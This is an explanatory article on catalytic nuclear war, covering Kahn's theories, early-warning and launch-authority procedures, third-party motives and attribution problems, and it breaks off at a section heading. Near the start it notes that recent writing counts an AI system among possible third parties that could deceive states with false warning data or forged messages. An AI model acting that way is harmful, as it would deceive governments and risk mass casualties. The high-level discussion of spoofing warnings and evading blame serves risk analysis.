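# Catalytic nuclear war: how a third party could provoke nuclear powers to fight each other

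## What catalytic nuclear war is

Catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two states that a third party deliberately provokes. The third party can be a government, a terrorist group, a single person or, in recent writing, an AI system. It stays out of the fighting and may have no nuclear weapons of its own. It gives one state a false reason to believe that the other has attacked or is about to, for example through a disguised bombing, false data in a warning system or a forged message. The provocation succeeds if the deceived government strikes and its rival strikes back.

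No catalytic nuclear war, or nuclear exchange of any kind, has ever occurred. The only nuclear attacks were the two American bombings of Japan in 1945, when no other country had the weapon. The evidence is therefore indirect, and consists of false alarms, attacks that people blamed on the wrong culprit, war games and strategists' arguments.

During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would set off a major exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to James Johnson in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. The strategist Herman Kahn counted catalytic war among four ways a war could start, according to Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a digest of Kahn's books. Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many people came to think the idea unworkable, but he disagrees in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in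 the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, the journal article behind the shorter piece. He argues that digital deception is becoming more accessible to non-state groups than acquiring or building a bomb.

The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances and remains unchanged when the reaction ends. The third party similarly hopes that the two states will destroy each other while it survives, ideally unsuspected. A catalyst also adds no energy to the reaction, which the ingredients already favour. Likewise, the third party supplies almost none of the destruction and relies on arsenals, war plans and suspicion that already exist. It could do very little with two nuclear states that trusted each other, such as Britain and France. Unlike a chemical catalyst, though, the third party would not come through intact, because it would have to live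 with fallout, a wrecked world economy and the chance that somebody works out who did it.

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses "catalytic" in a different sense, which can cause confusion. His "catalytic posture" is a small arsenal meant to make a stronger ally step in during a crisis. A state with that posture wants its ally's help and has no need to start a war between two other states.

### Other ways a nuclear war could start

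Intent distinguishes catalytic war from accidental and inadvertent escalation. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes both as unintended. Escalation is accidental when a state does something it never meant to do, because of a malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its forces. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but doesn't know that the act crosses a line for its adversary.

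An accidental war might begin when a wiring fault fires a missile and the country it hits retaliates. An unauthorized launch could happen if a government's control over its weapons is incomplete, for example if a submarine's officers fire their missiles without its order. Inadvertent escalation could happen if a navy fighting a conventional war sinks an enemy submarine without knowing that it carries part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent, and the enemy concludes that a nuclear attack is coming. Horowitz and his co-authors know of no accidental war in history, though they do find cases of unintended escalation.

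Proxy war also involves a third party, but as a sponsor that fights a rival through a client. In the 1980s, for example, the United States armed Afghan guerrillas who were fighting Soviet troops, and Moscow had a fair idea of who was paying. In a catalytic war, neither state has a sponsor, and each believes it is fighting its own war for its own survival.

The closest thing to a catalytic war is one that starts from a genuine fault in a warning system. A government sees signs of an attack that is not happening, blames its rival and launches. The war could then unfold just as a catalytic war would, and the only difference is that nobody arranged it. Past false alarms are therefore useful evidence on the subject. The similarity also leads writers to blur the categories. Johnson, for example, warns of third parties "catalyzing accidental nuclear confrontation", although the war he describes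 is accidental only for the two states that fight it, since a third party planned it.

Locks and codes on weapons guard against accidents and against officers acting alone. They do not guard against a catalytic war, in which the legitimate leader gives a genuine order based on a mistaken belief.

### The five steps

A catalytic war has to pass through five steps in order:

1. A trigger. The third party sets off an explosion, plants false warning data or forges a message.
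2. Detection. At least one of the two states notices the event, or what looks like one.
3. Blame. That state attributes it to its rival, which had nothing to do with it.
4. A decision to strike. Its leaders order a nuclear attack on the rival, or a conventional attack that leads to one.
5. Growth into an exchange. The rival retaliates, and the two go on to fight a nuclear war.

In one of Johnson's fictional scenarios in the Modern War Institute article, a non-state group carries out a cyber operation against two nuclear-armed rivals and hides its role, so each government thinks the other is responsible. One of them, convinced that an attack is imminent, strikes first. The other, which had done nothing, sees the strike as unprovoked and fights back. Johnson calls a deception aimed at both states at once a "double-sided" catalytic attack.

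That story depends mostly on what happens between the second step and the fourth. Johnson thinks the false blame would be believed because leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst about each other and then take less care to establish who was behind a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is an argument about psychology set inside an invented case, and Johnson allows that such stories can end differently. In a companion scenario, where the deception is false imagery of missile launchers on the move, he notes that technical checks might expose the fake, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through private channels.

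The fifth step is not automatic either. Kahn argued in 1965 that if the nuclear powers had reliable command and control and understood the idea of a controlled response, a first nuclear use would probably make everyone extraordinarily cautious. His prediction is untested, but a single strike on false evidence, though catastrophic, might not lead to the general war the third party wanted.

The triggers also lead the victim to make different mistakes. After a real explosion, the victim is right that a bomb went off but blames the wrong country. False warning data makes the victim believe in an attack that doesn't exist, and it can also suggest who to blame. If radar and satellites seem to show missiles rising from Russian silos, few people will ask whose they are.

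### Deterrence and the second-strike force

How a government behaves at the fourth step depends heavily on what it thinks would happen if it waited. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable destruction in return. This threat works against a nuclear-armed enemy only if some of the weapons, known as the second-strike force, can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. When both sides have such a force, the result is mutually assured destruction. Horowitz and colleagues write that this condition led Washington and Moscow to give preemption, which means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike, a smaller place in their war plans.

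A secure second-strike force also protects a government against deception, because the government can wait to see whether a warning of attack is real and still retaliate if it is. *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions*, a University of Illinois teaching glossary, defines crisis stability as a situation in which neither adversary has much incentive to attack first. A government that expects to lose its arsenal or its leaders in the first half hour of a war has more incentive to attack first, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

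Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so their crews can wait before firing. Missile silos are in known locations, and they are the main reason that launch on warning exists as an option. Under launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land, so that the warheads hit empty silos. Leaders must therefore act on sensor reports before any explosion confirms them.

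### How a warning reaches the American president

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and networks through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. One estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, puts the American version at about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects missile launches and assesses whether an attack is under way.

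Early warning of a missile attack relies on two kinds of sensor. Satellites carry infrared detectors that pick up the heat of a large rocket engine almost as soon as it ignites, anywhere on Earth. That signal disappears when the engines burn out, a few minutes into the flight. Ground-based radars detect the objects themselves once they come within range, then track them and estimate where they came from and where they will land. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the main American radars a range of about 3,000 miles and estimates that they would first detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. These radars are at five sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts.

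The practice of requiring both kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service describes an assessment that draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". A fault or trick that fools an infrared detector should leave a radar unaffected. This protection covers only missile attacks, because neither sensor would detect a forged message, or a bomb in a shipping container before it exploded.

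Three command centres receive the satellite data at the same time: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which warns of air and missile attack on the United States and Canada; US Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams at the first two tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is coming. According to Knight-Boyle, whether the president is told depends on that confidence, on whether other intelligence supports the warning, and especially on whether the United States is already in a crisis with an adversary. This matters for catalytic war because a false signal would travel further up the chain during a crisis.

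Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the process normally works from the bottom up, with more senior people joining the call as the evidence gets stronger. If a massive attack seemed to come without warning, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. The president then confers with the defence secretary and military commanders in what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces calls an emergency communications conference.

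Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers may offer counsel if they can be reached in time and the president is willing to listen, and the military must then transmit and carry out the order. No rule requires the president to wait for a second type of sensor to confirm an attack. Knight-Boyle points out that under severe time pressure a president might launch before the radars have reported. Dual phenomenology therefore guides the people who assess the warning but does not physically prevent a launch order. The president may also decide not to respond until a warhead lands.

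A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. If radars confirm an intercontinental launch ten minutes into the flight, about 20 minutes remain to assess the attack, make the calls, brief the president, decide, send the order and launch. The Pentagon could send out the order within about a minute of receiving it, according to Knight-Boyle. Analysts commonly estimate that the president would have ten minutes or less to decide. Submarine crews would need about 15 minutes to get their missiles ready, but they are under much less pressure because incoming warheads are unlikely to hit them.

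### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Outsiders know less about how the other nuclear states would handle a warning. Russia's system is the most like the American one. It uses both satellites and radars, but it has fewer satellites than the United States and relies more on radar, which would tend to shorten the time between a first warning and a decision. Russia's published doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president and lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for it. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have communications terminals for nuclear orders. It is unclear from public sources whether the president could get an order carried out without either of them. Both Russia and the United States keep land-based missiles ready to fire within minutes.

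China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles. A force kept this way cannot launch on warning, so a third party would have little chance of provoking a launch with false sensor data alone. But the US Defense Department reports that China is building warning satellites and radars, has put missiles into new silos and is working toward the ability to launch on warning. Analysts outside China think that some of its missiles now carry warheads in peacetime. The authority to launch rests with the top of the Communist Party and its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

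India has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and a council under its prime minister authorizes retaliation. Pakistan has made no such pledge, and its military has a large role in the National Command Authority, which controls its weapons. Most analysts believe that both countries store the bulk of their warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, though India's missile submarines are a growing exception. This puts hours, or at least many minutes, between a false report and a launch, unless a crisis has already led them to mount the warheads.

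They have less protection in other respects. Neither has a warning network on the American scale, and a missile could cross from one country to the other in under ten minutes. A mistaken strike there would more probably follow a real explosion, or reports that the other side was moving its launchers, than a satellite alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, US intelligence agencies wrote in their 2026 threat assessment that relations between the two "remain a risk for nuclear conflict".

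## Who would want to start someone else's nuclear war

Provoking a nuclear war between two other countries is extremely risky, so anyone who does it needs a strong reason. Strategists began looking for such a reason in the late 1950s, when there were three or four nuclear powers and many people expected far more. The best known was Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Kahn took catalytic war seriously but found the version people usually discussed implausible.

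### Where Kahn put catalytic war

Kahn (1960), in the journal *Daedalus*, listed five ways a nuclear war could start, the last of which was catalytic war. The first was accident, which covered false alarms, mechanical faults and officers acting without orders. In the second, which he called the rationality of irrationality, two governments each vow to stand firm over something that neither thinks worth a war, and then find that the other meant it. A government might also start a war by calculation, because every alternative looked worse, or a crisis might escalate into war.

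Kahn listed five ways a war could start, in his rough order of probability, with accident first and catalytic war last. Assuming that both sides were careful and competent, he thought accident was unlikely and the other four even less likely. He also warned that his categories overlapped, and that the weapons were so new that a war might start in some way nobody had thought of.

Two years later, in *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, Kahn cut the list to four but kept catalytic war. In Wohlstetter's summary, the other three were inadvertent war, war through miscalculation and calculated war. In a war through miscalculation, both sides want to win a confrontation and at least one misjudges the other. In a calculated war, one of the two warring states has decided to go to war.

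Most analysts at the time were thinking about other dangers. *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Kahn, 1963), a report for the Pentagon, summarized polls in which Kahn and others had asked American analysts how a thermonuclear war was most likely to start. The analysts usually ranked an unintended war during a very tense crisis first, a deliberate Soviet strike in such a crisis second, and a deliberate American strike third. The same three possibilities in normal times took the last three places. Kahn complained that about 90 percent of professional attention in the 1950s had gone to a deliberate Soviet attack in normal times, which ranked fifth out of six.

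Catalytic war isn't among the list's six types of war, but this is weak evidence that analysts dismissed it. The list sorts wars by whether there was a crisis and whether Washington or Moscow chose to fight, so it has no category for wars provoked by a third party. An analyst who feared that a forged warning might provoke a Soviet strike would have had to classify that scenario as a Soviet strike or an unintended war.

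### The Nth country problem

Kahn noted that catalytic war was a major reason some people feared the spread of nuclear weapons to ambitious countries. More broadly, strategists feared that each new nuclear state would add ways for a nuclear war to start. They called this the Nth country problem, with N standing for the number of nuclear powers at the time.

Observers in the early 1960s expected the number of nuclear powers to grow quickly. A 1962 essay on accidental war in New Left Review assumed steady growth through the decade and cited a prediction by the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow that 12 countries would be able to make fissionable material by 1965. President Kennedy said in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Only five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1965, and nine have nuclear weapons today.

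The fear had some basis in arithmetic, because the number of possible plots grows faster than the number of nuclear powers. With only two nuclear powers, there is no third to provoke them. With three, there are three possible plots, since each could try to set the other two against each other. With n nuclear powers there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2, because any of the other n − 2 powers could provoke a given pair. That gives 12 plots for four powers, 30 for five and 252 for nine.

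Most of the 252 combinations are absurd, such as Britain engineering a war between France and India. A plausible plot needs two states that already half expect to fight each other and a third that would benefit from the war, and only a few combinations fit. But the formula leaves out every state and group without nuclear weapons, and some of them could forge a message as well as a nuclear power could.

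Several writers studied the problem theoretically. Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian political scientist, wrote *The Rationale of Catalytic War* for a Princeton research centre in 1959. In 1960, Fred Iklé of RAND discussed what Nth countries meant for disarmament in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, wrote about the subject in 1985.

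Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, was more concerned with America's allies. His 1961 essay *Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N + 1 Country*, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), dealt with the next country to get the bomb, and in practice with whether Washington should help its European allies get it. Wohlstetter opposed this because he thought small national forces would be too vulnerable to a Soviet first strike to deter one, and that helping one ally would make the weapons spread further.

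The vulnerability of small nuclear forces also matters for catalytic war, because a government without a secure second-strike force is easier to rush into launching. The spread of small forces would therefore increase both the number of states that could be tricked into firing and the number that might try to trick others.

Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, an extract from *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, expected that as nuclear weapons spread, many countries would become able to start a war between two others, and some would come under pressure to do so. He also described a related trick, the "arranged accident", in which a large power that wanted to attack a small nuclear power could stage or fake a missile launch by its victim and then disarm it by force, with wide approval. This is a false flag, an act disguised so that someone else gets the blame, but it isn't catalytic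 war, because the deceiver wants to do the fighting itself. The motive is also easier to understand, since the large power picks a weak opponent and expects to win.

Kahn thought the world might have thirty or forty years before the system reached its breaking point. More than sixty have passed, but fewer states than he feared acquired nuclear weapons, so his forecast of what would happen if they spread widely has never been properly tested.

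With no cases to study, strategists wrote scenarios. Kahn said the possibilities were so complicated that one had to construct many scenarios to get a feeling for them. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. RAND was still writing scenarios in the 1980s. At the request of the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment, Digby, Millot and Schwabe (1988), in *How Nuclear War Might Start*, sketched early 21st-century conflicts ranging from battlefield use of nuclear weapons to strategic attack. They aimed to make officials think hard about nuclear use and so be better prepared to avoid it.

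Several of the RAND sketches assumed some success for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, or for the National Aerospace Plane, which the government cancelled in the 1990s. Scenarios help test whether a chain of events is coherent, but they become outdated quickly, and a vivid one can make an event seem more probable than it is. Kahn's example of a desperate state, an India losing a war to China, is unusual because something close to it happened two years after he wrote.

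### What the third party stands to gain and lose

The question of motive fits into one line of algebra. Suppose that a plot has a probability p of causing the war. The third party would gain G from that war and suffer harm H from its fallout and economic ruin. It also has a probability q of getting caught, in which case the punishment costs it C. The plot is worth attempting only if

p × G > p × H + q × C

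or, rearranged,

p × (G − H) > q × C

Each quantity is relative to what would happen if the third party did nothing. No government would calculate these quantities, and most are unknowable, but the inequality makes it easier to see where the candidates differ.

If the war would hurt the third party more than it helped, G − H is negative and no plot is worthwhile, however likely it is to work. If G is larger than H, the chance of success must still be high enough to justify the risk of punishment. That risk is probably higher if the plot fails, because two undamaged nuclear powers would have plenty of time to find out who tried to destroy them. After a successful plot, there may be nobody left in a position to investigate.

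Kahn gave two reasons for thinking that an ambitious country would not try to provoke such a war. First, the risks to the triggering country were so great that it was hard to believe any government could make the decision and carry it out, which concerns H, q and C in the inequality. Second, and in his view more important, he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt slow-reacting systems "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war, which concerns p.

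One such stop already existed. Under a procedure known as fail-safe, American bombers could take off on a warning and fly to a holding point, but they could go on to their targets only if the president gave a further, unequivocal order. A false warning might therefore get the bombers into the air without starting a war. Kahn thought that, despite such stops, a third party might still cause a catalytic war if it tried hard enough and had a large enough capability.

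The chance of getting caught depends on the method and the victim's suspicions. Kahn asked in 1962 how a nation should react if missiles from a submarine destroyed two of its cities and several countries might own such submarines. He added that if one country was the obvious suspect, another might be able to launch the attack more safely. Hostility between the two victims raises p and lowers q, so a third party would want to act during a crisis.

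### A rising state hostile to both rivals

In the usual story, a country ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world wanted the top two to destroy each other so that it would move up two places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country values this gain at 100 and the harm it would suffer from the war at 60, for a net gain of 40. Suppose too that the plot has a one in eight chance of working, because there is an even chance that the attacked power blames its rival, an even chance that it then decides to strike, and an even chance that the strike grows into an exchange. The expected gain is then 5. If the country has an even chance of getting caught and would then lose everything it has, also valued at 100, the expected loss is 50. Cutting the chance of getting caught to one in ten reduces the expected loss to 10, which is still twice the expected gain.

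China best fitted the description in the 1960s. Kahn named it in his *Daedalus* article as the outstanding example of a poor country that might become powerful while keeping the outlook of a desperate one. Already an enemy of the United States, it broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Mao Zedong had alarmed other communist leaders in Moscow in 1957 by saying that if a nuclear war killed half of mankind, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone.

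There is no known evidence that China ever tried to start a war between the superpowers. China is the nearest thing to a Cold War test of the theory, but it is only one case, and a successful or abandoned plot might have left no trace.

China would also have gained much less than theorists supposed. The first unified American war plan, finished in December 1960, called for nuclear strikes on China as well as the Soviet Union, whether or not China had joined the war. David Shoup, the commandant of the US Marine Corps, objected that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it wasn't even their war was not a good plan. If China had tricked the superpowers into fighting, it would probably have been among the first countries destroyed.

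A third party also can't count on its rivals to ruin each other equally. In September 1939 Stalin told the head of the Communist International, Georgi Dimitrov, that he saw nothing wrong in the capitalist countries having a good fight and weakening each other. He hadn't tricked them into it, but he had made a pact with Hitler that cleared the way for the war, and he hoped to profit from it. Germany defeated France in six weeks the next summer, and by June 1941 it was strong enough to invade the Soviet Union, which lost more than 20 million people.

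Estimates of the harm from nuclear war have also grown since Kahn wrote. In the early 1980s scientists began to argue that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could die, mostly of hunger, after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Other modellers think much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, and the dispute is unresolved. But a government that thought the estimate even half right would have little hope of moving up two places among the world's powers. It would also lose much of its trade, a much larger loss for a rising power today than it would have been for Mao's China.

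The ambitious motive therefore looks weak if leaders think about the consequences. But a leader might see things differently if he wrongly expected a short, limited exchange that left his own country untouched, and overconfidence about wars is fairly common.

### A desperate small state

Kahn considered another kind of catalytic war "much more likely and important", in which a desperate country believes that only a larger war could solve its problem. He imagined India losing a war to China and thinking that an American attack on China and Russia would save it. To India, he wrote, any way of bringing about that attack would seem as good as any other.

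Desperation changes the calculation mainly by reducing what the third party has to lose. Take the same invented numbers as before, with a gain of 100 for survival, harm of 60, one chance in eight of success and an even chance of getting caught. Now suppose the loss from punishment falls from 100 to 10, because the country expects to be conquered anyway. The right side drops from 50 to 5, which equals the left. The plot was clearly not worth trying before and now breaks even, although the chance of success and the harm from the war have not changed.

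The best evidence that a small state's leader can think this way comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 26 October 1962, expecting an American invasion, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He urged that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that he took this as a proposal to start a nuclear war. Castro knew that Cuba would be destroyed. But he did not deceive anyone, and his letter seems to have made Khrushchev keener to end the crisis.

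A war in 1962 also partly tested Kahn's Indian example. That October, China attacked across the disputed Himalayan border and routed the Indian army within a month. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru wrote to Kennedy asking for American fighter squadrons to defend Indian cities. China then declared a ceasefire and withdrew from most of the ground it had taken. India had no nuclear weapons and was not facing conquest, so its desperation was milder than in Kahn's story. Still, its leaders tried to bring in a great power by asking for help rather than by provocation.

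A desperate state has good reasons to ask for help instead of trying to provoke a nuclear war. An appeal has some chance of working and does not risk a nuclear war on the state's own borders. A secret plot takes preparation, and a country that is losing a war has little time for it. Such a country would also be an obvious suspect, since everyone would know it wanted a bigger war, and a government that received a convenient warning just then might look at it more carefully. The country could also surrender, as most defeated countries have. The plot starts to look attractive only when nobody will help and the enemy means to wipe the country out, which is rare.

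Kahn suggested that one might broaden the definition of catalytic war to cover any military or diplomatic method a country uses to draw larger ones into a conflict or to widen it. By that standard, he wrote, Serbia and Austria had set off a catalytic war in 1914. But neither planned a general war or tricked the great powers into attacking each other. Austria wanted to crush Serbia, and Germany had promised to support it. A definition that includes 1914 would also include most wars that countries were drawn into by their alliances, so it makes sense to keep the narrower one.

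### A group that welcomes catastrophe

For a group that wants mass destruction, the harm from the war is a further benefit, so H changes sign. With the earlier numbers, G − H becomes 100 + 60, or 160, and a one-in-eight chance of success has an expected value of 20. If the group's members expect to die or to be saved, the threat of punishment does not deter them, and the plot is worth attempting at any chance of success above zero.

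Private groups usually lack the means to start a nuclear war between other countries. Kahn worried that if nuclear weapons were bought and sold commercially, their price might fall to about $100,000, roughly a million dollars today, which a dedicated member of the middle class could save up. He listed guerrillas, terrorists and gangsters among the possible buyers and thought that a suitcase bomb would let a private group provoke a war between two nations. No such market developed, and no private group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon.

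Groups with something like this motive exist. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that a nuclear Armageddon was coming, tried to acquire nuclear weapons and explored for uranium on a sheep station in Australia. It had money, trained scientists and tens of thousands of followers. It made nerve gas instead and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Historians usually explain the attack as an attempt to head off police raids, so the case is evidence that an apocalyptic group wanted mass death, but not that it planned to make two countries fight.

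Other militants have had more worldly reasons to want conflict between two nuclear states. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two countries kept up to a million soldiers facing each other for most of the next year. Some analysts think the attackers wanted such a confrontation, partly because it would pull Pakistani troops away from the Afghan border, where they were hunting al-Qaeda, though nobody has proved this. A mobilization or a limited war would have been enough for that purpose, while a nuclear exchange would have destroyed the militants' own base.

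So the people with the least to lose from a nuclear war have usually had the poorest means of causing one. That holds only while provoking a war remains difficult, and Johnson argues that digital deception is getting easier.

### The French force as a trigger

Governments have been much more willing to drag an ally into a war than to make two rivals fight. In a hypothetical example Kahn gave in 1960, China, hard pressed over Taiwan, tells the Russians that it will strike the United States tomorrow and that they might as well join in because the Americans will hit them anyway. China deceives no one here, but exploits what it expects the Americans to do.

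In the 1960s people made much the same argument about France, which tested its first bomb in 1960 and had nuclear bombers on alert by 1964. President Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, but a French force could act as a trigger for the American one. If the Soviet army was overrunning western Europe and the United States hesitated, France could fire at Soviet cities. The Soviets might then strike the United States as well, because they couldn't be sure who had fired or because they expected the Americans to follow. Knowing this, the Americans might decide to strike first.

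The French strategist André Beaufre made a milder version of this argument. He argued that having several independent centres of decision within an alliance made it harder for the Soviet Union to predict the response to an attack, and so made an attack less likely. In 1974 NATO governments accepted part of this, declaring that the British and French forces contributed to the alliance's overall deterrence.

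The American government strongly disliked the idea. In a 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and not credible as a deterrent. They were dangerous partly because a French attack would ruin any attempt to keep a war limited. They lacked credibility because a French president who ordered an attack would be condemning his own country to destruction on the chance that the Americans would be dragged in. Washington might also tell Moscow at once that it had no part in the attack, and Moscow might believe it.

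Even in its crudest form, the French threat differed from catalytic war. France would already have been fighting for its life, and it would have fired its own weapons in its own name. France also made the possibility known in advance, because the threat could prevent an invasion only if Soviet leaders knew about it.

### Narang's catalytic posture

In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), a comparison of the smaller nuclear powers, Narang describes what he calls a catalytic posture, in which a state uses a small arsenal to get a stronger patron to intervene. The weapons are often unassembled and unacknowledged, and in a dangerous crisis the state threatens to assemble, reveal or test them. Narang argues that a state can choose this posture only if it has a patron with a strong enough interest in the state's survival or in regional stability.

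A state that prepares nuclear weapons to draw in a patron can't stay anonymous, as a third party in a catalytic war must, because the patron has to know who is preparing them to work out whom to help or restrain. The state can still keep its message secret from the public, for example by speaking privately to an ambassador or through activity at a missile base that American satellites are likely to notice.

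In return, the state wants weapons, a ceasefire or pressure on its enemy. A nuclear exchange between its patron and another great power would bring none of these and might well destroy the state. In terms of the inequality, the gain no longer depends on a war, so the state doesn't have to accept the harm of one and mainly has to deal with an angry patron.

Narang identifies three states that relied on a catalytic nuclear posture: Israel until about 1990, South Africa in the 1980s and Pakistan from the mid-1980s until its nuclear tests in 1998. The evidence for each is open to dispute.

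The evidence on Israel comes mainly from the October 1973 war. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and within two days Egyptian troops held the east bank of the Suez Canal and Syrian tanks had broken into the Golan Heights. According to Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of the ministers involved, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing for a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir turned him down. Reports have circulated since the 1970s that Israel nevertheless readied nuclear weapons or missiles. A full American airlift of arms began on 14 October. Narang interprets the episode as a signal that helped bring about the airlift, while the journalist Seymour Hersh called it blackmail.

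Other researchers doubt that Israel used its nuclear forces to pressure Washington into the 1973 airlift. A 2013 study by Elbridge Colby and colleagues for CNA, an American defence research organization, judged that Israel probably did something with its missile force early in the war and that American intelligence noticed. But the study found little to suggest that Israel meant this as pressure, or that it had much effect on American policy. The airlift also has a simpler explanation: the Soviet Union was flying arms to Egypt and Syria, Israel was running short of ammunition and tanks, and Washington did not want its ally to lose. Israeli officials may have taken precautions that Americans happened to see, which would look the same from a satellite as a deliberate signal.

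South Africa left the clearest statement of the strategy. In 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. He said that if the situation in southern Africa had become serious enough, the government would have told one or more major powers, such as the United States, about the weapons in confidence, to persuade them to intervene. Officials have described a further stage, in which South Africa would have announced its capability or tested a bomb. They feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including the Cuban troops in Angola.

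South Africa never got past the plan's first stage, which was to keep silent about its bombs, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The United States would have been an unreliable patron, since Congress had imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986. The South African government destroyed most of the programme's records, and much of what outsiders know comes from officials who had an interest in making the bombs sound defensive. Historians disagree about whether the strategy drove the programme or the weapons scientists built the bombs first and the government found a use for them later.

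Pakistan's case centres on the spring of 1990, when an uprising in Indian-controlled Kashmir led to high tension between Indian and Pakistani forces. President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals in May, and the crisis eased. Hersh reported in 1993 that Gates was sent because American intelligence had detected signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for use. Narang treats the episode as an example of the posture working as intended.

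Robert Oakley and William Clark, then the American ambassadors in Islamabad and New Delhi, later said they had seen no credible evidence of nuclear preparations. In their account, Washington feared a conventional war that could escalate, and Gates went to prevent it. Both versions could be partly true. American officials already believed that Pakistan could assemble a bomb quickly, which may have made them act sooner even if nobody in Pakistan moved a weapon.

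Pakistan lost its American patron soon afterwards. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan in 1989, so Washington no longer needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which the US Pressler Amendment required for aid to continue, and most military and economic aid stopped. After its 1998 nuclear tests, Pakistan adopted what Narang calls asymmetric escalation, threatening to use its own nuclear weapons early against an invading Indian army.

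## A real nuclear explosion blamed on the wrong state

The most direct way for a third party to provoke a nuclear war is to set off a nuclear bomb in one country and let its government blame a rival. Kahn and his contemporaries mostly had this version in mind, and Soviet negotiators raised the danger of a third-country attack in the 1970 arms talks. This version is also the hardest to attempt, since the third party needs a nuclear weapon.

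For the plot to work, the victim must blame the wrong state and strike it before discovering the mistake. How easily that could happen depends first on how the weapon arrived.

### How the weapon arrived

A land-based missile is the worst weapon for framing another state. Warning satellites detect the heat of a launch and so reveal which country the missile came from. Other governments have photographed silo sites for decades, and even a mobile launcher has to fire from some country's territory. A third party could frame a rival this way only by launching from inside the rival's borders. But a victim without warning satellites, such as India or Pakistan, would have to ask a friendly government where the missile was launched or wait for wreckage.

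The same satellites would detect a missile rising from the sea, but a launch point in international waters wouldn't reveal who fired it. Only six countries operate submarines with nuclear ballistic missiles (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India). The missile's heat signature and flight path would narrow the list further, but the victim might still be unsure for some time. In *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018), Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, considers an attack on an aircraft carrier group or on anti-submarine forces. He suggests that if the victim couldn't tell whose submarine was responsible, it might try to destroy every submarine that threatened its nuclear forces, including those of an uninvolved country.

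An aircraft is slower, and radar operators can check their recordings to see where it came from. But they may track an aircraft without identifying it. In May 1987 Soviet air defence crews tracked the light plane that Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew from Helsinki to the edge of Red Square, and some mistook it for a Soviet aircraft. Drones and cruise missiles fly low, so radar may miss them. After both were used to attack Saudi oil facilities in September 2019, the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, while Washington blamed Iran. UN investigators concluded months later that the Houthis had not launched the attack, and Iran has always denied involvement.

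A smuggled bomb leaves no flight path, which makes it the obvious choice for a third party. Investigators would have to rely on shipping records, intercepted calls, the debris and any accomplice they could catch. The people involved often expose a deception. When gunmen attacked Mumbai in 2008, some carried false Indian identity cards, and according to Hayes their controller tried to ensure that none of them survived. Police captured one alive, and he told them that he came from Pakistan.

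### What the debris can show

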